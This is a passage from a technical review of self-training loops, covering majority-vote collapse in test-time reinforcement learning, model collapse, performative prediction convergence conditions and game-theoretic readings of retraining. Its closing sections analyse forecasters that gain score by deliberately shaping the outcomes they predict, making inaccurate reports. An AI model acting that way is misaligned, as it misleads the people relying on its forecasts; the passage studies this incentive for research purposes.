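In a real network, problems share far more than one parameter. Ding therefore trained small Transformers to read six digits and decide whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with correct labels, the networks were right on 82% to 92% of new inputs. Training then continued using only the majority vote among each network's own answers.

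Ding removed the shared direction by running the network on each input twice, the second time with the input's two halves swapped, and subtracting the second output from the first. The subtraction cancels any change that raises the output equally for every input. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding a single adjustable number to every output. The table gives the strength of this shared direction relative to the average effect of a training step on the problem it was computed from.

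| Network | Runs that collapsed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 190 of 252 |
| Shared direction removed | 0 of 168 |
| Restored at strength 0.3 | 132 of 168 |
| Restored at strength 1 | 167 of 168 |
| Restored at strength 3 | 168 of 168 |

This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse in this network. Subtracting the two outputs also builds in the fact that exchanging the halves always reverses the correct answer, which could have prevented the collapse by itself. But the networks with a restored direction also had this fact built in, and most of them collapsed.

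The ordinary networks also collapsed more often with more training problems. One of them collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems, but in all six with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the initial answers less certain, increased collapse too.

The theory was much less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Before training, Ding measured how strongly a gradient step on one problem moved the others, then used these values in the simulation to predict how often each network would collapse at each training-set size. The predicted rate was on the correct side of 50% in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. On average, the simulation gave a 46% chance of collapse, but 71% of runs collapsed. One network started out so confident that the theory predicted a shared bias would barely grow, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

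The simulation was better at ranking runs by risk. Given one run that collapsed and one that did not, it assigned the higher risk to the collapsed run 87% of the time, mostly because it correctly rated the networks without a shared direction as safe. One reason for the errors is that the couplings change during training. Making a network more certain of its answer to one problem can make it more certain of its current answers to others, which protects against collapse. In one network, this protective effect fell to about a sixth of its initial strength within one pass through the data. The couplings changed little in the ordinary networks, so their unexpected collapses must have another cause.

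### Shared weights in pretrained language models

In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) measured the couplings in three pretrained language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Ding had not tested any pretrained language model. They used multiple-choice questions with ten options and trained on one question at a time until one letter reached a probability of 95%. Before training, they simulated each run from the initial probabilities and the measured couplings. These simulations predicted the winning letter better than a statistical model fitted to the actual outcomes, although neither gave well-calibrated probabilities.

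Even for a single question, the result depended on shared weights. When training lowers the probability of the trailing answer letters, it can pull one of the two leading letters down more than the other. The letter in second place can then be more likely to win than the one in first, which cannot happen if each answer has its own independent logit.

Training on several questions together strengthened this effect. In sets of 64 questions, the letter that led at the start won 68% of the time, close to the 67% the simulations had predicted. Without sharing, it won 83% of the time. The simulations also closely predicted which letters would become more common across the set. Training on some questions can therefore push the answers to others towards particular letters, as a shared direction would. Hwang and colleagues studied sets of at most 64 questions with single-letter answers, so their experiments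 do not establish a critical number of problems for models that write out long solutions.

### When correct answers disappear from the samples

A model can recover from a wrong majority answer to a question only if it still produces the correct answer some of the time. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through TTRL and found that recovery is often possible only during a brief early period, which they call the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window".

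Their main example is Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500. Among the problems the model ultimately got wrong, the correct answer received about 58% of the votes at the start and almost none in the last third of training. Some decline is inevitable because these problems were selected for ending with a wrong answer, but the high starting share means that many of them initially had a correct majority and lost it.

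Lin and colleagues also recorded the flip rate, the fraction of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rose early in training and fell once the model had settled on an answer to each problem. The correct answer appeared in 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high, but in only 3.3% after it had fallen. A developer can compute the flip rate without knowing any correct answers, and it fell before test accuracy did. However, a developer cannot tell from a low flip rate alone whether the model has settled on right or wrong answers.

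Average accuracy can rise despite these losses. The Llama model's overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, even though 53.8% of the MATH-500 problems had degraded by the end of training and only 0.2% counted as newly learned. Lin and colleagues explain that gains on problems the model could already solve outweighed the losses on the others. Stronger models lost much less, and for Qwen3-4B, 0.8% of the problems degraded and 0.4% were newly learned.

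Lin and colleagues describe the loss as irreversible because degraded problems rarely recovered. Hwang and colleagues found the same persistence in a different setting when they continued training on some sets of questions for 300 steps. None of the 1,792 questions that had settled on a letter later switched to another. In their simulations, the leading letter usually stopped changing long before any letter reached 95%, so a developer who waits for near-certainty will usually intervene too late.

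Larger votes can prevent only some of these losses. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two sources of wrong labels. The first is chance in a small sample, as when the correct answer has a probability of 55% but loses a vote of three. More samples reduce this error. The second occurs when the model's most probable answer is wrong. If the correct answer has a probability of 45% and a single wrong answer has the rest, a larger vote makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Wang and colleagues point out that we generally can't identify this second error without outside supervision, because the votes look the same whichever answer is correct.

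## Predicted numbers: when they settle, run away or oscillate

Some self-training loops feed back a number, such as a price, a waiting time or a rating. Unlike probabilities, these numbers can grow without limit or swing more and more widely. A literature search found no experiment that repeatedly retrained a language model on its own numerical predictions, so the results below are derivations for simple models unless a study is named.

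### Training on the predicted number itself

Suppose a model predicts 100, and the developer trains it using squared error with 100 as the target. The error is zero, so neither a gradient step nor a refit changes anything. Every number is therefore a fixed point, and a model that predicts 100 when the true value is 70 will keep predicting 100.

Nothing corrects the prediction between rounds, so small errors in the procedure add up. A constant error of 0.5 per round turns a prediction of 100 into 150 after 100 rounds. Proportional errors compound, so an error of 2% too high each round multiplies the prediction by 1.02¹⁰⁰, or about 7.2, after 100 rounds. An error of 2% too low each round leaves only about 13% of the original value. Independent random errors partly cancel, and with a standard deviation of 0.5 per round they typically move the prediction by about 5 over 100 rounds.

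Common training methods can cause a proportional error. Ridge regression, for example, fits a straight line while penalising large weights. Suppose a model predicts w times its input, the inputs have an average square of 1, and the penalty is λ times the squared weight. Each refit to the model's own predictions then divides w by 1 + λ. With λ = 0.02, the weight shrinks 7.2-fold in 100 rounds. *Model Collapse Demystified* (2024) derives exact formulas for the test error of ridge regression when each generation learns from labels that the previous one produced.

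### Refitting a bell curve

A model can also predict a distribution over numbers, such as a bell curve with mean 50 and variance 100. In each round, the developer draws n numbers from the curve and refits the curve to them. The standard refit uses the sample average as the new mean and the average squared distance from that average as the new variance.

This refit underestimates the variance. The samples have an average squared distance of σ² from the true mean, where σ² is the current variance. However, the refit measures distances from the sample average, which is by definition the point with the smallest average squared distance to the samples. The sample average misses the true mean by a squared distance of σ²/n on average, and the measured variance is too small by the same amount. The expected new variance is therefore

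σ² − σ²/n = σ²(n − 1)/n

With n = 100, the curve loses 1% of its variance per round on average, the same rate at which two tokens lose variety with batches of 100. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 37, but a few unusually wide curves raise this average, and in a typical run the variance falls to about 13. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n corrects the average, but the variance in a typical run still falls to about 36 because the errors multiply, so a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original variance.

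The mean also drifts. With the standard refit, the curve's average variance falls by as much as the variance of its mean across runs rises, so the two always add up to 100. The curve eventually becomes a narrow spike, and across many runs the positions of the spikes have the original mean of 50 and the original standard deviation of 10. One run may settle near 43 and another near 61. *Context Collapse* (2026) similarly describes the late stage of model collapse as a narrow, low-variance distribution.

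### When the outcome responds to the prediction

Even if developers train a forecaster on real outcomes instead of its own predictions, its forecasts can change those outcomes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of a model whose prediction of a stock market fall leads investors to sell, which causes the fall. Other forecasts make the predicted outcome less likely, as when a predicted traffic jam sends drivers to other roads.

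The simplest model of this response is a straight line. If the model predicts x, the outcome is ax + b, and a refit makes this outcome the next prediction:

x′ = ax + b

The fixed point is b/(1 − a). Each round multiplies the distance from it by a, the slope in the slope test. The table uses b = 10 and a first prediction of 10.

| a | Fixed point | First five predictions | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
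| 0.5 | 20 | 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75, 19.375 | settles at 20 |
| 1.5 | −20 | 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25, 131.875 | runs away |
| −0.5 | 6.7 | 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25, 6.875 | settles in shrinking swings |
| −1 | 5 | 10, 0, 10, 0, 10 | alternates for ever |
| −1.5 | 4 | 10, −5, 17.5, −16.25, 34.375 | oscillates in growing swings |

If training adds the same error b to the number each round, then a = 1 and there is no fixed point unless b is zero. With the 2% error, each round multiplies the number by 1.02, so a = 1.02 and b = 0.

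With a = 1.5, an accurate prediction exists, because a prediction of −20 leads to an outcome of −20. But retraining moves predictions away from this value, so they rise if they start at −19 and fall if they start at −21. If the first prediction is 10, the outcomes exceed the predictions by 15, then 22.5, then 33.75. The error grows every round even though the developer always trains on fresh, correctly measured outcomes.

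When a = −1, the predictions alternate between two values that depend on the starting value, such as 8 and 2 or 10 and 0, so neither pair is a limit cycle. Any two successive predictions average 5, which is the fixed point, so a developer who noticed the alternation could find the fixed point from a single pair.

Real outcomes also vary for other reasons. If each outcome includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the forecasts for a = 0.5 keep fluctuating around 20, with a standard deviation of about 1.15.

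### Smaller steps and older data

By the slope rule for partial steps, moving the prediction only a fraction η of the way to the outcome changes the multiplier from a to

1 − η(1 − a)

The multiplier's size is below 1 exactly when a is below 1 and η is between 0 and 2/(1 − a). With a = −1.5, any positive step smaller than 0.8 keeps the oscillation from growing. A step of 0.4 makes the multiplier zero, so a prediction of 10 moves straight to 4.

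With a = 1.5, a smaller step only slows the runaway. At a step of 0.1, the distance from the fixed point doubles about every 14 rounds. Small steps also slow loops that would have settled with a full refit. With a = 0.5, a full refit halves the distance every round, while a step of 0.1 takes between 13 and 14 rounds to halve it.

Training on older outcomes can have a similar effect. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that adding data from past rounds makes retraining converge for a broader class of problems. In the number map, suppose the developer refits to the average of the last two outcomes. With a = −1.5, the swings then shrink by about 13% per round instead of growing by 50%. With a = 1.5, the forecast still runs away, with a multiplier approaching 1.32 per round.

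### A general condition for convergence

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extends this analysis to models with many parameters. Once a model with parameters θ is in use, new data appear with distribution D(θ). In repeated risk minimization, each round refits the model to these data. The fixed points are called "performatively stable" models, and they have the lowest possible loss on the data they bring about.

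Their theorem uses three quantities.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ε | sensitivity | changing the parameters by a distance d shifts the data distribution by at most εd |
| γ | strong convexity | the loss curves upwards in the parameters at a rate of at least γ in every direction |
| β | joint smoothness | the gradient of the loss changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data |

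They measure the shift in the data by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. If

ε < γ/β

then repeated refitting converges to a single stable model from any start. In words, the data must respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how sharply the loss singles out one best model.

The proof tracks how the difference between two models changes in one round. If the models differ by d, their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients of the loss differ by at most βεd. Near the minimum of the loss, the gradient grows at a rate of at least γ, so this difference can move the minimum by at most βεd/γ. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ, which is below 1. When the model predicts a single number and the loss is squared error, β equals γ and ε is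 the size of a, so the condition is that a lies between −1 and 1.

Perdomo and colleagues call their conditions necessary because they can construct a loop that fails to converge when any one of them is missing. One of their counterexamples is the number map with a of 1 or more. In another, the outcome responds very weakly to the prediction, but the loss is not strongly convex. The model predicts a number θ between −1 and 1, the outcome is y = εθ, and the loss is βyθ. This loss is linear in θ, so each refit moves θ to the end of the range with the opposite sign to the outcome. The model alternates between 1 and −1 however small ε is.

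A loop that violates the condition can still converge, as the sin x map does with a sensitivity of exactly 1. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states only that convergence is not guaranteed if one of the assumptions fails.

The condition also does not depend on the direction of the response, since a = 1.5 and a = −1.5 have the same sensitivity. Perdomo and colleagues' separate theorem for gradient steps has the same limitation. With β = γ = 1, it requires ε to be below 1/2 even for very small steps, yet the number map with a = −1.5 converges for any step below 0.8.

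### Stable models that predict badly

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. In one version of their example, a model that forecasts heads with probability ½ + θ changes the true probability to 0.7 + 0.1θ. Refitting settles at θ = 0.222, where the forecast and the true probability are both 72.2%. A forecast of 75% leads to a true probability of only 72.5%, but its average squared error is slightly lower (0.2000 instead of 0.2006) because the higher forecast makes the coin more one-sided and easier to predict.

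The difference is tiny here, and Perdomo and colleagues prove that it stays limited if the loss is strongly convex and does not change too fast with the data. With weak limits, however, the stable point can be a very bad choice. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable point has the highest loss of all models when each is judged on the data it produces. Repeated refitting is guaranteed to converge to this worst model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

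### Neural networks

A neural network usually violates the assumption of strong convexity, because many settings of its weights give the same predictions. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoid this by measuring everything in terms of predictions instead of weights. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction even if it isn't in the weights.

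They prove that refitting converges to a single set of predictions if

√(Cε) · M/γ < 1

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to the predictions, and γ is the strong convexity of the loss in the predictions. M is the largest gradient of the loss with respect to a prediction, and C roughly limits how much rarer the model can make any kind of input. This result requires a convex class of models, in which the average of any two prediction functions also belongs to the class. Networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex class. For them, the proof covers squared error, requires 2√(Cε) · M/γ to be below 1, and guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the stable predictions. The neighbourhood shrinks as the network gets better at approximating the required functions.

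The relaxation comes with a stricter measure of how much the data change, the χ² divergence, which is infinite if the new data include values that previously had probability zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the number map above, where every change in the forecast moves the outcome to a single new value. Mofakhami and colleagues show that the earth mover's distance cannot simply replace the χ² divergence, by constructing a loop that would then alternate between two models for any ε.

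Mofakhami and colleagues tested the theorem on real loan records with simulated reactions from the applicants. When a network with six hidden units rejected an applicant, the program replaced the applicant's easily changed features, such as the number of open credit lines, with those of another applicant. The loop converged at both settings where the theorem guarantees approximate convergence. However, the network is far smaller than a language model, and the researchers chose the rule for the simulated reactions because it satisfies their assumptions. The blog post *Performative Prediction made practical* describes such strict assumptions as a general obstacle to using the theory in practice.

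### Numbers written as tokens

Language models usually write a number as a string of tokens. *Regression Language Models for Code* (2025) represents 72.5 as 10⁻¹ × 725, using six tokens for the number's sign, the exponent's sign and size, and the three digits. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) describes transformers that use a single token for the whole three-digit part, so 199 and 200 are separate tokens.

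*Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) points out that the usual cross-entropy loss doesn't depend on how far a wrong number is from the right one. If the right answer is 200 and the model gives it a probability of 60%, the loss is the same whether the other 40% goes to 201 or to 900. A fully trained model still reproduces the frequencies in the data, and *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) shows that this is a valid way to predict numbers.

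The model therefore learns a distribution over strings, and the developer must choose how to turn it into a prediction. *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) explains that the best choice depends on the error measure. The mean is best for squared error, the median for absolute error, and the most likely string for exact matches. In the paper's example, a model rates a product review 1 star with probability 0.3, 3 stars with probability 0.3 and 5 stars with probability 0.4. The most likely string is "5", the median is 3 and the mean is 3.2.

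In a self-training loop, this choice determines what the model learns.

| The developer refits the model to | Result |
|---|---|
| many samples | almost no change in one round, then slow drift until one rating remains |
| the most likely string | certainty of 5 after one round |
| the median | certainty of 3 after one round |
| the mean | certainty of 3.2 after one round, a string the model had never produced |

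Only the first and last options keep the expected rating at 3.2, and of these only sampling preserves variety for a while. Sampling at a low temperature favours the most likely string, so it also shifts the expected rating. With very large batches at a temperature of 0.8, the mean rating rises from 3.20 to 3.25 in the first round and reaches 4.64 after ten rounds.

If the model gets one digit wrong once in a hundred samples, writing 900 instead of 200, the mean rises to 207, while the median and the most likely string stay at 200. Training on the mean therefore introduces an error of 3.5% in one round.

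In practice, different ways of reading out a number can give similar errors. Lukasik and colleagues used PaLM-2, a family of language models from Google, to rate the similarity of sentences from 0 to 5. Replacing greedy decoding with the mean of 16 samples reduced the typical error from 1.078 to 1.028 for the smallest model, and only from 0.628 to 0.610 for the largest. *RELISH* (2026) notes that this kind of method also takes more computation.

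The choice matters in another way if the outcomes respond to the forecasts. Suppose a model publishes a separate sample for each of many towns, the outcome in each town is 10 plus *a* times its own forecast, and the developer refits the model to all the outcomes. The mean then follows the number map, and each round multiplies the standard deviation by the absolute value of *a*. With *a* = −1.5, both the swings in the mean and the spread grow. If every town receives the same number, the outcomes are all equal and the spread disappears after one refit, but the number still oscillates.

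These derivations assume that the model always writes a valid number. *Decoding-based Regression* warns that many language models lack a separate token for each digit, and that common sampling methods can pick tokens that do not form a number. Discarding these outputs would add another filter to the loop.

### The closest experiments

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) repeatedly fed GPT-4's numerical answers back to it without training it on them. In one task, they told GPT-4 a man's age and asked how long he would live. They then drew a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan and asked again using that age. They ran 100 such chains for 12 rounds each, at a temperature of 1.

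The distribution of answers settled after about two rounds for lifespans and about eleven for the box-office earnings of films. Individual chains kept moving, but the overall distribution stayed the same. If GPT-4 behaves like an ideal Bayesian reasoner, this final distribution shows its prior, or what it would expect before seeing any data.

In another task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and estimated the probability of heads, which a program used to generate the next ten flips. The estimates moved towards 0 and 1. Zhu and Griffiths interpret this as GPT-4's prior, but random drift could produce a similar result. If GPT-4 reported the observed share of heads, the procedure would be equivalent to the two-token loop with batches of ten, and more than half of the chains would reach 0 or 1 within 12 rounds.

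*A Tale of Tails* (2024) trained one transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two integers, then trained a second on the first one's answers, some of which were wrong. The second model stopped improving after about 300 million examples, while a model trained on correct answers kept improving. The paper ran only one such round, so it doesn't show how the predictions would change if a third model were trained on the second's answers.

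## Self-training as a game: which learning rule each loop follows

Game theorists study rules by which players adjust to one another, and several self-training loops follow such rules exactly or nearly. A game consists of players, the actions open to them, and payoffs that depend on everyone's actions. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own action. We can treat a loop on one prompt as a game in which each sampled answer is the choice of one player in a large population. The model's probability for each answer is then the share of the population that chooses it, and training changes these shares.

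*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) grades correspondences of this kind by how exact they are. In an identity, two fields use different names for the same thing. In a reduction, a theorem connects two different things. In an analogy, two things share only a form, and the correspondence fails under certain conditions. The table uses similar labels for the matches that hold in a model with one prompt and a separate logit for every answer. In a network whose prompts share weights, most of these matches become analogies.

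| Loop | Learning rule | How exact the match is |
|---|---|---|
| Refit on the most probable answer | best response | identity |
| Refit on the majority answers of small groups | best response to a small sample of players | identity with unlimited groups |
| Add the most probable answer to a pool of all earlier ones, then refit | fictitious play | identity |
| Refit on answers that a second sample confirms | replicator dynamics in rounds | identity with unlimited samples |
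| Small policy-gradient steps | replicator dynamics in continuous time | theorem for one simple rule, analogy for the usual ones |
| Train on plain samples | none, because all payoffs are equal | identity on average, but it leaves out drift |
| Refit a forecaster on outcomes it influences | alternating best responses | identity with unlimited outcomes |

### Best response and fictitious play

Suppose a player earns 1 if its answer matches that of a randomly chosen member of the population, and 0 otherwise. If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.4, answering A earns 0.6 on average and answering B earns 0.4. The best response is A, so refitting the model on its most probable answer moves the whole population to the best response in one round.

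Refitting on majorities of three is a noisier version of best response. Each new player sees three members of the old population and plays the best response to those three. This is close to adaptive play, a learning rule in which players respond to a random sample of recent history and occasionally make mistakes.

In fictitious play, players respond to the average of all past play. A loop does the same if it keeps every earlier prediction in a pool, refits the model to the pool, and adds the model's most probable answer. Starting from 6 As and 4 Bs, it adds an A every round, and A's share of the pool reaches 90% after 30 rounds and 99% after 390. If the loop instead adds a random sample from the model, then even with the same pool it is no longer fictitious play but Pólya's urn, where A's share settles at a random value.

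Game theorists have proved that fictitious play converges to equilibrium when two players have opposite interests or when all players have the same interests. Garrido-Merchán notes that it can cycle in other games.

### Replicator dynamics

A simple filter produces replicator dynamics. The developer draws answers in pairs, keeps only the pairs that match, and refits the model to a very large number of them. Both answers in a pair are answer i with probability pᵢ², so the new probability of answer i is pᵢ²/S, where S is again the sum of the squared probabilities. If the answer's payoff is pᵢ, the average payoff is S, and each round multiplies the answer's probability by its payoff divided by the average. Training on samples drawn at a temperature of 0.5 gives the same update. With two possible answers, a probability of 0.6 rises to 0.692, 0.835 and 0.962 over three rounds.

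In continuous time, with uᵢ for the payoff of answer i and ū for the average payoff, replicator dynamics is

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that a simple learning rule follows this equation closely when its steps are small. After giving an answer and receiving a payoff u between 0 and 1, the learner moves its probabilities a fraction αu of the way towards certainty of that answer. In a self-training loop, this is a partial refit on one sampled answer, weighted by its reward. As α shrinks and the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/α, the random path approaches the solution of the equation. The theorem covers only a fixed, finite stretch of time.

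Plain self-training shows why that restriction matters. Every answer has a payoff of 1, so the equation predicts no change. With two answers, each step of the actual process multiplies the expected variety p(1 − p) by 1 − α². It halves after about 69 steps with α = 0.1 and after about 6,900 steps with α = 0.01. The equation describes the early rounds well, but in the long run one answer's probability approaches 1 for any fixed α.

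The usual policy-gradient step on logits differs from replicator dynamics even on average, because it changes the logit of answer i in proportion to pᵢ(uᵢ − ū). Hwang and Hwang show that replicator dynamics corresponds to a natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the probabilities and so drops the factor pᵢ. The factor matters most near certainty. With agreement rewards and steps of 0.1, the natural gradient takes a probability from 0.6 to 0.99 in about 64 steps, while the ordinary gradient needs about 610. Both methods lead to the same answer in this example. With a smoothing term in the loss, Hwang and Hwang prove that the two methods have the same equilibria and that each equilibrium is stable under both or neither.

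Replicator dynamics also leaves out sampling noise, which can decide which answer wins when two are nearly tied. Hwang and colleagues calculate the probability that the runner-up overtakes the leader in majority-vote training when every answer has its own logit. For small steps, this is the probability that a normally distributed random number exceeds the initial gap between the two logits. Its standard deviation is proportional to the square root of the step size, so quartering the step size halves the gap that sampling noise can typically overcome. In their simulated example with ten answers, two of them nearly tied for the lead, the runner-up won 30% of the time.

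In language models, this formula fits the outcomes only if one multiplies the step size by 12 to 40, because it leaves out the effect that trailing answers have on the leading ones through shared weights. The single-prompt game therefore does not reliably predict which of two close answers will win.

### Agreement as a coordination game

A reward for agreement gives all the samples the same payoff, which is the reward if they match, whatever the answer is, and nothing otherwise. Game theorists call this a pure coordination game. Another example is drivers choosing which side of the road to use.

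The game has an equilibrium for each single answer, where everyone gives that answer, and one for every even split among several answers. With the four words that might follow "So long and thanks for", there are 15 equilibria, four of which put all the probability on one word. The other 11 are unstable under replicator dynamics, because an answer that becomes slightly more probable than the others has a higher payoff, which raises its probability further.

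Replicator dynamics cannot cycle in this game, because the chance that two samples agree never falls. That chance is S, the sum of pᵢ². Its rate of change is the sum of 2pᵢ dpᵢ/dt, and substituting pᵢ(pᵢ − S) for dpᵢ/dt gives

dS/dt = 2(Σpᵢ³ − S²)

The expression in brackets is the variance of the probability of an answer drawn from the model, since that probability has an average of S and its square has an average of Σpᵢ³. A variance cannot be negative, so S cannot fall. S stays constant only if all the answers with nonzero probability are equally likely, and the model is then at an equilibrium. For the four words, S is 0.331 and Σpᵢ³ is 0.125, so S initially rises at a rate of 0.030.

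The probabilities cannot cycle, because S rises whenever they change and a cycle would return them, and therefore S, to their earlier values.

The same argument works for ordinary policy gradients and for networks with shared weights. The expected reward on a prompt is Σpᵢuᵢ. A policy gradient differentiates this while holding the payoffs uᵢ fixed. Since each uᵢ equals pᵢ, the result is Σpᵢ∇pᵢ, which is half the gradient of S. Training therefore climbs the average of S over all prompts, so it cannot cycle if the steps are very small and follow the exact gradient. S can still fall on one prompt while the average rises. The argument does not cover sampling noise, large steps or optimizers with momentum, such as AdamW.

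Voting in larger groups rewards something slightly different from the agreement of two samples. Hwang and colleagues prove that, with voting, the most likely answer gains on every other answer on average if each answer has its own logit. This also rules out cycles in the average dynamics.

The samples can agree on a false answer at equilibrium, because the payoffs do not depend on the question. If every sample names Lyon as the capital of France, they all earn the full reward. A single sample that says Paris earns nothing, so the reward discourages the correct answer.

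Even when the correct answer has the higher payoff, the loop reaches it only from some starting points. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, agreement on one action has a payoff of 3 and agreement on the other has a payoff of 1. The action with the higher payoff is the best response only if more than a quarter of the population already chooses it. If that action is the correct answer but starts with a probability of 20%, both best response and replicator dynamics lead to the wrong answer.

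### The forecaster and the world as two players

When outcomes respond to a forecast, the game has two players with different roles. Treutlein and Hudson's *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* considers a forecaster that reports a probability p for an event, where the report changes the event's actual probability to f(p). A report is a fixed point if p = f(p), which means it is accurate once people have reacted to it.

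A scoring rule gives the forecaster a score once the outcome is known. The rule is strictly proper if reporting the actual probability is the only way to maximise the expected score for an event that the report cannot influence. One example is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Training a language model with cross-entropy loss trains it to maximise this score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast does not influence the outcome, and that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956.

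In Treutlein and Hudson's game, the forecaster picks p to maximise its expected score for an event with probability q. The other player, the world, picks q to be as close as possible to f(p). The forecaster's best response is p = q, and the world's is q = f(p). Both conditions hold exactly when p = q = f(p), so the Nash equilibria are the fixed points of f.

This result depends on the forecaster treating q as given, even though its own report helped determine q. In training code, a stop-gradient has this effect because it keeps a quantity's value but sets its derivative to zero. Supervised training on recorded outcomes needs no stop-gradient, because each outcome enters the program as a plain number, with no formula connecting it to the forecast.

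Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that publishes a model's forecast of a bank run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual probability of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, where f has slopes of 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. The slope at 60% is greater than 1, so by the slope test, repeated retraining moves away from 60% and settles at 10% or 90%. A first forecast of 50% leads to 47.6%, then 44.6%, and eventually 10%, while a first forecast of 70% eventually leads to 90%.

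### Conditions for reaching a fixed point

Treutlein and Hudson analyse several ways of training such a forecaster.

Repeated retraining replaces p with f(p) each round, so the two players take turns giving their best response to each other. Retraining converges if it starts close enough to a fixed point that passes the slope test. It converges from any starting point if f shrinks the distance between any two values of p by at least some fixed proportion.

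A gradient step moves the report part of the way towards f(p). If the scoring rule is smooth and the steps are small enough, a report that starts near a fixed point converges to it when the slope of f there is below 1, as with partial steps in the number map. For more than two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues use a stricter condition, which requires the report's largest local effect on the probabilities to be smaller than the scoring rule's lowest curvature divided by its highest. This ratio is 1 for the quadratic score, which penalises squared error.

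In practice, training uses individual outcomes instead of the probability f(p). The average gradient is the same, but Treutlein and Hudson do not prove convergence for this case and instead cite a related result on performative prediction.

Treutlein and Hudson's result on no-regret learning covers any method whose average regret falls to zero. Regret is the difference between the forecaster's total score and that of a competitor who knows f(p) in every round but not the outcome. With the quadratic score, reporting 60% for an event with an actual probability of 70% adds 0.01 to the regret per round on average. They prove that the average regret tends to zero exactly when the average distance between p and f(p) does. The proof assumes a strictly proper score, limited variance in the scores, and continuity of f and of the expected scores. The logarithmic score meets the variance condition if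 the reports stay away from 0 and 1.

Even with low regret, the reports can keep moving between several fixed points, but if they converge, the limit is a fixed point. Regret here compares all scores on the outcomes that the forecaster's own reports produced. If it instead used the outcomes that each competitor's reports would have caused, low regret would require making the highest-scoring report, which may be inaccurate.

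They also find that prediction markets come close to fixed points if every trader is small. A small trader can barely change the market's forecast, so its score depends mostly on accuracy.

### Forecasters that gain from their influence

A forecaster that takes its influence into account can often raise its score by making the event more predictable. In the bank-run example with the quadratic score, the expected penalty is 0.24 at the fixed point of 60% and 0.09 at the other two. A report of 100% raises the actual probability of a run to 94.6% and has the lowest possible penalty, 0.054, so the best report is inaccurate. The logarithmic score has an unlimited penalty for false certainty, but its best report is still about 97%, which leads to an actual probability of about 94%.

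The problem also arises with a single fixed point, as in the biased-coin example, and it grows with the forecaster's influence. Suppose f(p) = 0.6 + a(p − 0.6), so the only accurate report is 60%. With a = 0.25, the report with the best quadratic score is 65%, which makes the actual probability 61.25%. With a = 0.5, the best report is 100%, which makes the actual probability 80%. A small exaggeration improves the score because the penalty for inaccuracy grows with the square of the error, while the gain in predictability grows in proportion to the exaggeration.

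Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this affects every strictly proper scoring rule. For any point strictly between the extremes, they can construct a response f with a slope below 1 that has its only fixed point there, even though some other report scores better. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best report has probability zero of being a fixed point, unless that report lies at the edge of the range.

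If there are two possible outcomes and a known limit on how much the report can influence them, a scoring rule can make the best-scoring report as close to accurate as desired. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such rules impractical because the penalty for the same error has to vary exponentially across probabilities. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee this accuracy. In 948 random examples with five outcomes and the quadratic score, the distance between the best-scoring report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10. These were simulations in which the probabilities changed linearly with the report, so they don't show how large the errors would be in practice.

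In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) had found a similar incentive to manipulate outcomes in a model that also includes audits, and had constructed a simple class of scoring rules that avoids the problem in that model.

Plain self-training is the special case f(p) = p, where every report is a fixed point. A model that maximised its score by influencing what it predicts would still become certain, because it can predict its own output perfectly if that output never varies.

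An agreement reward leads to certainty even when the outcome's probability is fixed, because it is not a proper score. It amounts to scoring a report by the probability it gave to the actual outcome, rather than by the logarithm of that probability. If an event has a fixed probability of 60%, reporting 60% earns 0.52 on average, while reporting 100% earns 0.60.

### Training data that depend on the predictions

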